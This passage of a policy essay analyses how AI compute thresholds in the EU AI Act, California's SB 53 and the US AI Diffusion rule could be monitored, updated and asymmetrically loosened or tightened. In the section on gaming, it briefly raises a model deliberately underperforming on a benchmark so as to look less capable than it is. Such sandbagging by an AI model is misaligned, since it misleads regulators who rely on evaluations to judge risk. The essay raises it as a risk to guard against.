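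The Digital Omnibus gave lawmakers a chance to change the threshold themselves. They amended parts of Article 97, on delegated powers, but left Article 51 unchanged. On 23 November 2026, the European Commission's text of Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25. Uuk's summaries of that month's AI Board and Advisory Forum meetings mention no proposal for a new one.

The European Commission's public explanations have changed little over this period. An earlier question-and-answer document stated that the AI Office continuously monitors developments and that the Commission "may" update the threshold or introduce additional ones. The Commission's *General FAQ* uses "must", which is closer to the law, but keeps the condition "when necessary". Neither document specifies what finding would make a change necessary.

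According to the earlier document, the purpose of updating the threshold is to make sure that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". This favours reading 10^25 as a rule about the current leaders rather than about a fixed level of capability.

The Commission may have had good reasons to wait. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but capable models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took less than 10^25 operations, are a reason to lower it, and no single figure can fix both problems. Or the Commission may have been busy with other work, since it can set its own priorities where a law sets no date, as LexisNexis points out. Outsiders can't tell which, because Article 51(3) does not require the Commission to publish a decision to leave the threshold alone.

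A fixed deadline for updating the compute threshold would have changed the Commission's legal position. A 2012 EU regulation on biocides required the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, and Sweden sued. In December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled in *Sweden v Commission* that the Commission had breached a clear and unconditional duty. The Commission did not adopt the criteria until 2017, so even losing the case did not make it act quickly. But a government that sued over the compute threshold would have a harder case than Sweden did, because it would first have to prove that a change had become necessary.

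### How California replaced a power with a report

California's legislature considered a stronger mechanism than a yearly report but dropped it. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier models, he convened a working group to propose a new framework. Arnold and Bernardo (April 2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, urged the group to make updating a central part of the framework. They called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy", because without it a law may soon stop covering the systems that lawmakers had in mind. They warned that legislators would probably leave it out unless somebody championed it.

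They expected three obstacles: companies worry about sudden changes that upset their plans, legislators worry that an agency will stretch a law far beyond its purpose, and state agencies may lack the knowledge to revise a technical definition.

An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. By September 2025 legislators had replaced this power with the Department of Technology's report, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The committee lists this among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The committee gives no separate reason for removing the Attorney General's power, but fear that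 an agency would stretch the law could explain it.

The change makes updates much slower. The Attorney General could have revised the definition through a rulemaking. Now the department has to assess the evidence and submit a report, a legislator has to introduce a bill, both houses have to pass it and the governor has to sign it. No one in the legislature has to respond to the report. An ordinary California statute normally takes effect on the following 1 January, so a change recommended in January 2027 would apply from January 2028 at the earliest, unless two-thirds of each house voted to treat it as urgent.

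The department also has limited experience of the subject. Its established job is to approve and oversee the state's own information technology projects. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires it to consider the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies. The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as the act's purposes allow. A new federal threshold could therefore change California's advice even if the technology had not changed.

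Other state reports could eventually help. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General on what whistleblowers have disclosed. But the first of these are due on the same date as the department's own first report, so the department can't count on having them in time. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an online tracker, had no report on file in August 2026 and lists due dates for every January until 2039.

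Legislators had a reasonable case for keeping the decision. Choosing whom a law covers is partly political, and the Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, would have been deciding how far the office's own powers extend. Arnold and Bernardo suggest a compromise in which the law states the purpose of any update and limits what the update can do. For example, the law could have let the Attorney General move the threshold only between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, and only to keep the law focused on frontier models.

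### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Lawmakers can avoid repeated decisions by tying a rule to something that changes with the technology. The US Commerce Department did this in its January 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and model weights.

The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the strongest open-weight one. If a developer released an open-weight model more powerful than a closed model that needed a licence, the closed model would become exempt without any official having to notice the release or amend the rule.

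The department had in effect made the premise about closed weights a condition of the rule, so the control stopped applying to each model once the premise was no longer true of that model.

One weakness of this design is that it can only loosen controls. New open-weight models can release closed models from control, but nothing can bring in a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Another weakness is that it gives part of the decision to whoever publishes the next strong model. A Chinese developer could free American weights from American export controls, and a company with both open and closed models could publish an open model partly to free a closed one.

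The third problem is deciding which model is more powerful, since a model can lead in one skill and trail in another, as Kimi K3 did. If regulators used an average score, an open-weight model with strong general skills could exempt a closed model with much more dangerous cyber skills. They could avoid this by comparing models separately on each dangerous skill.

The rule was never tested in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, and on 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with countries the rule placed in a lower tier. Neither reason concerned the self-adjusting exemption, so the withdrawal is little evidence of whether such a mechanism can work. It does show that automatic adjustment does not protect a rule from a new government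 that rejects the whole policy.

### How often planned reviews work

Older fields of regulation have more experience with scheduled updating. Researchers call a programme "planned adaptation" when the regulator commits in advance to re-evaluating a rule and arranges to gather the new evidence it will need. Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen surveyed American environmental, health and safety regulation in 2010 and found few programmes that did both. Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener later distinguished adaptation that leaves the decision to officials from adaptation that happens automatically, as under the AI Diffusion rule.

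The main AI laws each lack something the 2010 definition requires. California has a review date but no substantial programme for gathering evidence. The EU has staff, a scientific panel and legal powers to obtain evidence, but no date for re-evaluating its threshold.

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review American air-quality standards at least every five years, with advice from a committee of independent scientists. The agency has often been late. It set a standard for small airborne particles in 1987 and should have reviewed it by 1992. The American Lung Association sued, and the missed deadline gave it a clear breach to take to court. In 1994 a federal court in Arizona ordered the agency to finish the review, and new standards followed in 1997.

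A survey of one country's regulation from 2010 suggests that lawmakers should not expect much from a review clause unless they also pay for the evidence and make someone answerable for the result. However, the survey can't provide a success rate for AI laws.

### Choosing the parts of a trigger

A date or a finding can trigger a review, and the two work better together. A date is easy to plan for and hard to dispute, but it may come long after the assumption has failed. A finding can start a review sooner, but only if someone is looking for it. A regulator could take measurements on fixed dates and begin a full review whenever a measurement crosses a set level. A missed measurement should also trigger a review, since otherwise the regulator could avoid one by not measuring.

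The level has to leave time for the response. Suppose that a quantity grows by a factor of g each year and the response takes d years. Then:

trigger level = limit ÷ g^d

At two evaluators per developer, the EU unit that Stan described can cover at most 18 developers. If the number of developers grows by half each year and recruiting more staff takes a year, the review should start at 18 ÷ 1.5, or 12 developers. If the number doubles each year, the review should start at nine. A trigger set at 18 would leave the unit overloaded for a year while it recruited.

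The designer must also decide how long a reading has to persist before it triggers a review. If measurement error wrongly puts one reading in five over the level, two in a row will occur by chance only one time in 25, provided the errors are independent. They often won't be, because a dataset that omits certain developers in March will probably omit them in September. During those six months, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a further factor of about three, at Ho's best guess of a tenfold fall each year. That delay is acceptable before changing a threshold for everyone, but one confirmed theft of weights should be enough for a response.

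Someone outside the body responsible for the threshold should judge whether it still works. In the EU, the scientific panel is the obvious candidate, because the European Commission sought members with expertise in compute measurement and wanted the panel to advise on classifying models. The panel could publish an opinion on the threshold, but the Commission would have to promise to respond by a certain date, or lawmakers would have to require it to.

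The remaining choice is what happens if that date passes without an answer. Under current law, the old figure stays. The rule could instead expire, as the Washington rent act would have done without its extensions, but then opponents could end the rule just by delaying the decision. Or the independent body's recommended figure could take effect unless lawmakers rejected it. That would guard best against inaction, but it would give an advisory body the kind of power that California's legislators refused to give the Attorney General.

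Under a milder default, the panel would publish its measurements and the threshold they supported if the Commission missed its deadline. The law would stay the same, but the public would know that a review was overdue and what the panel had found so far.

### A monitoring plan for three premises

The following plan applies these choices to the EU rules. The levels and deadlines are illustrative, and no law requires this plan.

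| Premise | Indicator | When to check | Trigger level (illustrative) | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tracks training compute | Of the models that match an up-to-date reference model, the share trained with 10^25 operations or fewer | 1 March and 1 September | More than 10 percent, twice in a row | The AI Office considers each missed model for designation within a month; the Commission decides within six months whether to add a capability test |
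| Risk tracks training compute | Of the models above 10^25 operations, the share close to the frontier | 1 March and 1 September | Less than 50 percent, twice in a row | The Commission decides within six months whether to raise the threshold, after testing the models that would leave the class |
| Few developers can train frontier models | Developers that released a model in the past year with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute | 1 March, before the Commission proposes the next budget | 12, against a limit of 18 | The AI Office requests more staff and ranks developers by risk, so that it can examine the riskiest first |
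| Developers keep control of their weights | Rank of the best open-weight model in each dangerous skill, on private tests | Every quarter, and after a major release | Among the top ten | Within two weeks, the AI Office tests the model with its safeguards removed and warns those who need to prepare; officials stop relying on recall for that skill |
| Developers keep control of their weights | Confirmed thefts or leaks from a developer whose best model is ahead of all open-weight ones | Whenever someone reports a case | One | The developer informs the AI Office within three days, and the AI Office checks security at the other leading developers |

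The scientific panel could publish the figures on compute, the AI Office could count the developers it supervises, and outside evaluators could run the private tests. California could use the same September figures, which would reach the Department of Technology in time for its January report.

Most of these responses rely on powers the Commission already has, such as designating individual models. Changing the threshold would take a delegated act and at least three months, unless Parliament and the Council both cleared it sooner. The duty to report stolen weights within three days might need new legislation.

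If both compute indicators cross their levels at once, raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more of the capable models, while lowering it would do the opposite. The prepared response should then be to add a capability test, because no other compute threshold would reduce both errors. Even if only the second indicator crosses its level, the Commission would need separate evidence that models leaving the class could safely be released from the duties that apply to it.

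### Legal certainty and gaming

Companies can fairly object that a moving threshold makes planning hard. Developers design their infrastructure up to a year before training, so lowering the threshold in the meantime could impose duties they had not budgeted for. To address this, Arnold and Bernardo propose reviews at predictable intervals, with set procedures and adequate notice. Lawmakers could also apply a lower threshold only to training runs that start after a notice period. The EU has made a similar allowance. According to the European Commission, providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

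Such protections delay changes to the rule, which matters if a dangerous model appears below the threshold. The Commission can designate that model and leave the threshold unchanged for everyone else until the next scheduled change. The states lack this power, so they face a harder choice between giving notice and acting quickly.

The current EU arrangement does not give companies much certainty either. Since early 2025 they have known a change was under discussion, but not when it might come or how large it would be. If trigger levels and measurements were published, companies could see a change approaching.

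Developers can also game indicators. A developer might deliberately have its model underperform on a benchmark so that it seemed less capable than the reference model, or keep a strong model in-house so that it did not count as a release. Arnold and Bernardo consider training compute harder to circumvent than other measures, though they regard distilled models as a real difficulty. Private tests and checks by evaluators inside companies would make the other indicators harder to manipulate. Agreement between two indicators that rely on different data would be more convincing than a single indicator.

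Selective evidence can distort a review even when it is honest. Providers have a strong incentive to tell the Commission about weak models above the threshold, since raising it would free them from duties, but little incentive to report their own capable models below it. If the Commission relied on what companies volunteered, it would hear mostly about weak models that the threshold wrongly includes. It should use the public datasets and its own tests to look for capable models that the threshold misses.

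Officials can also distort an indicator. To avoid a review, an agency could change the reference model or decide that a borderline developer does not count. The monitoring plan should therefore fix the definitions before each check. If the agency changes a definition, the plan should require it to publish results under both the old and new versions.

### Making someone answer a warning

Good indicators don't guarantee a response. The EU still had no new threshold in November 2026, despite requests from governments, support from experts and an item on its own list of priorities. California's department could submit a careful report every January until 2039 without the legislature debating any of them.

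A duty to respond is more realistic than a duty to change the rule. The Commission could be required to publish within 60 days whether it accepts the panel's finding, what it will do and why. It could answer that the threshold still works, provided it gave evidence. A refusal without reasons would give a court something definite to review, and a missed deadline would be even easier to prove.

This remedy is weaker against a legislature, because a legislature can repeal its own deadlines and courts will seldom order it to pass a law. California could at least require a committee to hold a public hearing within 90 days of each report, with testimony from the department's officials and from critics of the existing definitions. Legislators could still keep the 10^26 threshold after hearing the case for changing it.

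## Why loosening and tightening need different tests

When a premise fails, some parts of the rule may need to become stricter and others more lenient. For example, if training compute predicts risk badly, a regulator has reason to exempt Llama 3.1 405B and to cover DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3.1 405B was the false alarm in Hobbhahn and colleagues' trial, and DeepSeek-V3 was the miss.

*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian American think tank, predicts both errors if California keeps SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. The commentary assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months. Most recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter, so the errors may grow sooner than it implies.

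Exempting a dangerous model can do far more damage than covering a harmless one, and changing a rule has drawbacks of its own. A regulator would ignore both facts if it used one standard for loosening and tightening a rule, exempting any model that is probably harmless and covering any that is probably dangerous. Simple arithmetic shows how each fact affects the decision.

### When a change is worth making

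Let p be the probability that strict rules are necessary, either for one model or for a whole class. Three costs matter:

- K is the cost of strict rules that turn out to be unnecessary, such as wasted paperwork and delayed products.
- L is the harm that follows if strict rules are necessary but missing.
- s is the cost of switching in either direction, for example to write new guidance and retrain staff.

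Strict rules have an expected cost of (1 − p)K, because they are wasted only if they are unnecessary. Lenient rules have an expected cost of pL. A regulator with lenient rules should therefore tighten them if (1 − p)K + s is less than pL, which means:

tighten if p > (K + s) ÷ (K + L)

A regulator with strict rules should loosen them if pL + s is less than (1 − p)K:

loosen if p < (K − s) ÷ (K + L)

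| K | L | s | Loosen below | Tighten above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The probability needed to justify strict rules depends on how much harm missing rules do compared with needless ones. If missing rules do nine times as much damage, a 10 percent chance that strict rules are necessary is enough to justify them. Switching costs create separate thresholds for tightening and loosening. In the last row, a regulator who thinks the chance is 10 percent falls between the two and should keep whichever rules are already in place. Two governments could therefore read the same evidence correctly and still have different rules because they started with different ones. If switching costs are as high as the harm from needless rules, loosening never brings a net benefit, even when the rules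 are certainly useless.

Nobody can measure p or L precisely for an AI model, and Leveson would distrust anyone who tried. The formulas are more useful for showing what a proposed standard implies. For example, if changing the rules does no harm in itself, someone who wants 95 percent certainty before any tightening is assuming that a needless rule does 19 times as much harm as a missing one.

A regulator could also build the gap between the two tests into a rule. A model might enter the systemic-risk class when it comes within 8 points of the leader on a capability index, and leave only when it is more than 16 points behind. Small errors in the index would then seldom move a model in and out of the class. The drawback is that providers of equally capable models could have different duties. If two models were both 12 points behind, the provider of one already in the class would keep its duties,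 but the provider of a new one would not take them on. The first provider could fairly object, so the gap should be no wider than the burden of switching justifies.

### Choices that nobody can undo

The formulas assume that the regulator decides once, on the evidence available. Often the regulator could wait for better evidence, and waiting is more valuable when one of the choices is permanent. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed this problem for land that people can develop but never restore. If more information about the land's natural value is coming, preserving it for now has an extra value because it keeps both options open, even for a decision-maker who is not averse to risk.

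Suppose K and L are totals over five years, with the same values as before (K = 1, L = 9, s = 0.5). Suppose also that a six-month study will show whether strict rules are necessary. Six months is a tenth of the period, so correcting a mistake after the study limits the loss to a tenth of K or L, plus the cost of switching. The rules are strict now, and the regulator puts p at 0.04, just under the cutoff for loosening.

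If the regulator can reverse the decision, loosening now is slightly better than waiting for the study, with an expected loss of 0.56 rather than 0.58. Loosening now means losing 0.5 for the switch, plus a 4 percent chance of losing another 1.4 (0.9 in harm and 0.5 to switch back). If the regulator waits, there is a 96 percent chance that the strict rules are unnecessary, in which case it loses 0.1 by keeping them six months longer and 0.5 by switching afterwards.

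The result changes if loosening allows a developer to publish a model's weights, since nobody can recall them. The regulator then faces a 4 percent chance of the full harm of 9. This raises the expected loss from loosening now to 0.86, so waiting is clearly better.

The same calculation gives the cutoffs for other cases:

| | Everything can be reversed | Acting now has a permanent effect | Waiting has a permanent effect |
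|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen now if p is below | 0.05 | 0.01, if a developer would publish weights once free of the rule | 0.21, if companies would leave for good during the study |
| Tighten now if p is above | 0.55 | 0.63, if companies would leave for good under the new rule | 0.11, if a developer would publish weights during the study |

Irreversibility can thus favour either stricter or looser rules. If model weights might be published, that is a reason to be slow to loosen, and to tighten quickly when a release is near. If companies and investment might be lost, that is a reason to loosen quickly and tighten slowly. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* (Pommeret and Prieur, 2009) studies the same conflict in environmental policy, where damage to nature may be impossible to undo and money spent on preventing it may be impossible to recover.

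A company's departure is easier to reverse than the publication of model weights, however. The company may return after the rule changes, or a competitor may take its place, although its engineers and data centres may take years to replace. Published weights stay public, but this matters little if an equally dangerous open-weight model is already available. A regulator would therefore have to check what others have published before relying on this argument.

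The cutoffs for tightening in the first two columns are high because the imagined study would give a conclusive answer in six months, so imposing a rule now and perhaps withdrawing it then is rarely worthwhile. Real studies are less conclusive, which makes waiting less valuable, and a regulator with no study under way gains nothing by waiting. Anyone who argues for delay on these grounds should be able to say what evidence is coming and when.

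### Where the AI Act treats the two directions differently

EU lawmakers wrote several such differences into the AI Act. The clearest are in its rules for particular uses of AI, which are separate from its rules for general-purpose models. Annex III of the Act lists "high-risk" uses in areas such as biometric identification and the administration of justice, and the European Commission can add uses to the list or remove them.

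Under *Article 7*, the Commission can add a use to the list if it belongs to one of the listed areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. It can remove a use only if the use no longer poses any significant risk and the removal does not reduce the overall level of protection. If a use poses a significant risk, but a smaller one than the listed uses do, the Commission can't add it, nor can it remove it if it is already listed. Switching costs create the same kind of gap between the tests in the formulas, though lawmakers may have had other reasons for this one.

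The Commission has to consider the same eleven criteria whether it is loosening or tightening the rules. Several correspond to terms in the model, including the possible extent of the harm, the likely benefits of using the system, and how easily someone could correct or reverse a bad outcome. The Commission must not treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible.

The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts some systems from the list, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. The Commission needs "concrete and reliable evidence" to either widen or delete an exemption. It may widen one when the evidence shows that some listed systems are harmless, but it must delete one when the evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection.

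| What changes | To tighten | To loosen |
|---|---|---|
| List of high-risk uses (Article 7) | The use is in a listed area and at least as risky as those on the list | The use poses no significant risk any longer, and overall protection does not fall |
| Exemptions from the list (Article 6) | The Commission must act on concrete and reliable evidence | The Commission may act on concrete and reliable evidence, if overall protection does not fall |
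| Designation of a single general-purpose model (Article 52) | The Commission can designate a model at any time, using criteria in the Act | The provider must wait six months and offer new reasons, and the Commission may still decline to reassess |
| Compute threshold (Article 51) | When necessary | When necessary |

If the Commission reassesses a model under Article 52 and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again, according to the European Commission's text. This limits the burden of repeated requests, but six months is a long time for a model that competitors may overtake within the year.

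The compute threshold has no such asymmetry. Article 51 does not require stronger evidence for raising it, which would free some models from duties, than for lowering it. The article also does not forbid changes that reduce protection. The threshold therefore comes with the least guidance on how to respond when a premise about the technology fails, even though it is the provision that depends most directly on one.

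### Does regulation only ratchet upwards?

Critics of regulation sometimes argue that rules get tightened but not loosened. An official who loosens a rule may be blamed for the next disaster, but nobody blames an official for a product that never came to market. Companies that have already paid to comply may also want new competitors to have to pay. If the critics are right, governments would act on a monitoring programme's evidence for tightening rules and ignore its evidence for loosening them.

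The asymmetries in Articles 6 and 7 seem to fit this argument, but recent history fits it less well. The US Commerce Department withdrew its AI Diffusion rule before companies had to comply with most of it, and New York dropped distilled models from its RAISE Act before the act took effect. The EU loosened the AI Act itself in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The official text dates the Parliament's approval to 16 June and the Council's to 29 June, a month later than the adoption date in the Parliament's own timeline.

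The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk uses on the list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028. Some of its other changes have no end date. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems used purely for convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger people.

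But the same regulation tightened the Act. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to companies that supply a system for this purpose, or that lack adequate safeguards when such output is foreseeable. The AI Office also gained powers to inspect premises and impose daily penalties when it supervises systems built by the same developer as the model they use. Six days after the Omnibus took effect, the Commission began to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and new duties to label AI-generated content started to apply, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

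The claim that regulation never loosens is therefore false. It could still be true that loosening tends to be more temporary than tightening. The largest concession in the Omnibus was a delay, after which the duties will apply without another vote, while the new bans have no expiry date. But one law isn't enough evidence to tell whether this is the usual pattern. The bars on lowering protection apply only to the Commission, and only when it uses its delegated powers. The Parliament and the Council can amend the Act directly, as they did in July, so the bars make loosening harder but don't prevent it.

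### Whether evidence about a premise drove either change

The European Union's recitals on the delay attribute it to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. These problems made compliance more expensive than lawmakers had expected. The failed assumption was that institutions would be ready by August 2026, and the recitals contain no new evidence that high-risk systems had become safer.

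In the model, K had risen while p stayed the same, which can be a good reason to loosen. If K doubles from 1 to 2 in the earlier example, the cutoff for loosening rises from 0.05 to about 0.14. But this reason lasts only while the standards are missing, and lawmakers chose fixed dates. The duties for listed uses will start in December 2027 even if the standards are late again. Fixed dates give companies certainty but may lead to pressure for another delay.

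Lawmakers also wrote that they were simplifying the Act without reducing the protection it is meant to provide. This is hard to reconcile with 16 months in which the duties do not apply, unless the duties would have achieved little without the standards, which lawmakers don't argue in the recitals.

Lawmakers again gave cost as their reason for relaxing the duty on staff knowledge. They cited data showing an extra burden, particularly for smaller companies, but did not give the figures.

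The new ban is more closely tied to facts about the technology. Lawmakers cited the spread of "nudification" apps since they passed the Act, and referred to the yearly review of prohibited practices that the Act requires. In effect, they had found that the original list of prohibitions no longer covered the worst uses. They gave no measurements for this either, but nobody disputes that such apps exist, and precise figures probably would not have changed the decision.

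Neither change followed from measuring a premise against a limit set in advance. The start of enforcement for general-purpose models did not depend on new evidence, because lawmakers had fixed the date in 2024. The Omnibus also shows that lawmakers recognise switching costs. It gave providers of generative systems already on the market four extra months to add machine-readable marks to their output, and existing high-risk systems can mostly stay on sale under the old rules until their design changes significantly. Companies that had prepared for the original deadline also had switching costs, because some had spent money earlier than they needed to.

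### Who should carry the burden of proof

People who want stronger evidence for tightening point to the burden of acting on fears that never come true. The Reason Foundation praises SB 53 for responding to demonstrated risks instead of "hypothetical harms", and for gathering information that could justify further rules later. People can imagine many more harms than will occur. Even light duties can be wasteful. The foundation objects that large developers must file California's quarterly risk summaries even when nothing has changed, and warns that if such reports become routine paperwork, legislators may turn to heavier rules.

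If a regulator waits for demonstrated risk, the demonstration might be a catastrophe. Nobody has to be harmed first if the regulator accepts a dangerous ability shown in a controlled test, such as a model building a working cyberattack. A regulator that insists on actual victims is treating L as small or repairable, which few people believe about the worst harms from AI.

Others want stronger evidence for loosening. There is similar caution in the civil-society letter that Uuk summarised, which called for full enforcement of the AI Act, and in the bars on lowering protection in Articles 6 and 7. Companies that would gain from an exemption hold most of the evidence about their own models, while other people would bear much of the harm if that evidence were wrong. A good safety record may also result from the rule itself, as Justice Ginsburg argued about voting rights.

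This position can also go too far. If protection must never fall, a duty that achieves almost nothing has to stay, because removing it might reduce protection by a tiny amount. That is equivalent to setting K to zero, so the formula never allows loosening. The word "overall" in Articles 6 and 7 leaves the Commission some room to argue that a gain elsewhere offsets a small loss.

The disagreement is partly about facts that monitoring could supply, such as how much compliance costs and how often exempt models turn out to be dangerous. It is also about values, such as how many needless rules people would accept to avoid one disaster. Better measurements would narrow only the disagreement about facts, so lawmakers themselves have to decide how much weight to give each error, preferably before a particular company's model is at stake.

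Whatever one's values, a mistaken exemption is harder to notice than a mistaken duty, which is a practical reason to test loosening and tightening differently. A rule that requires reporting produces evidence about whether it is necessary, and an exemption usually ends the reports. The difference is smaller for rules that keep a product off the market, because nobody learns how the product would have behaved in use.

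A regulator can reduce this problem by changing duties one at a time. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, it could lift the expensive duties first and keep incident reporting for another year. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, it could start with reporting and an independent test, then add costlier duties if the results justified them. K is small for the cheap duties, so imposing them takes less evidence and removing them takes more.
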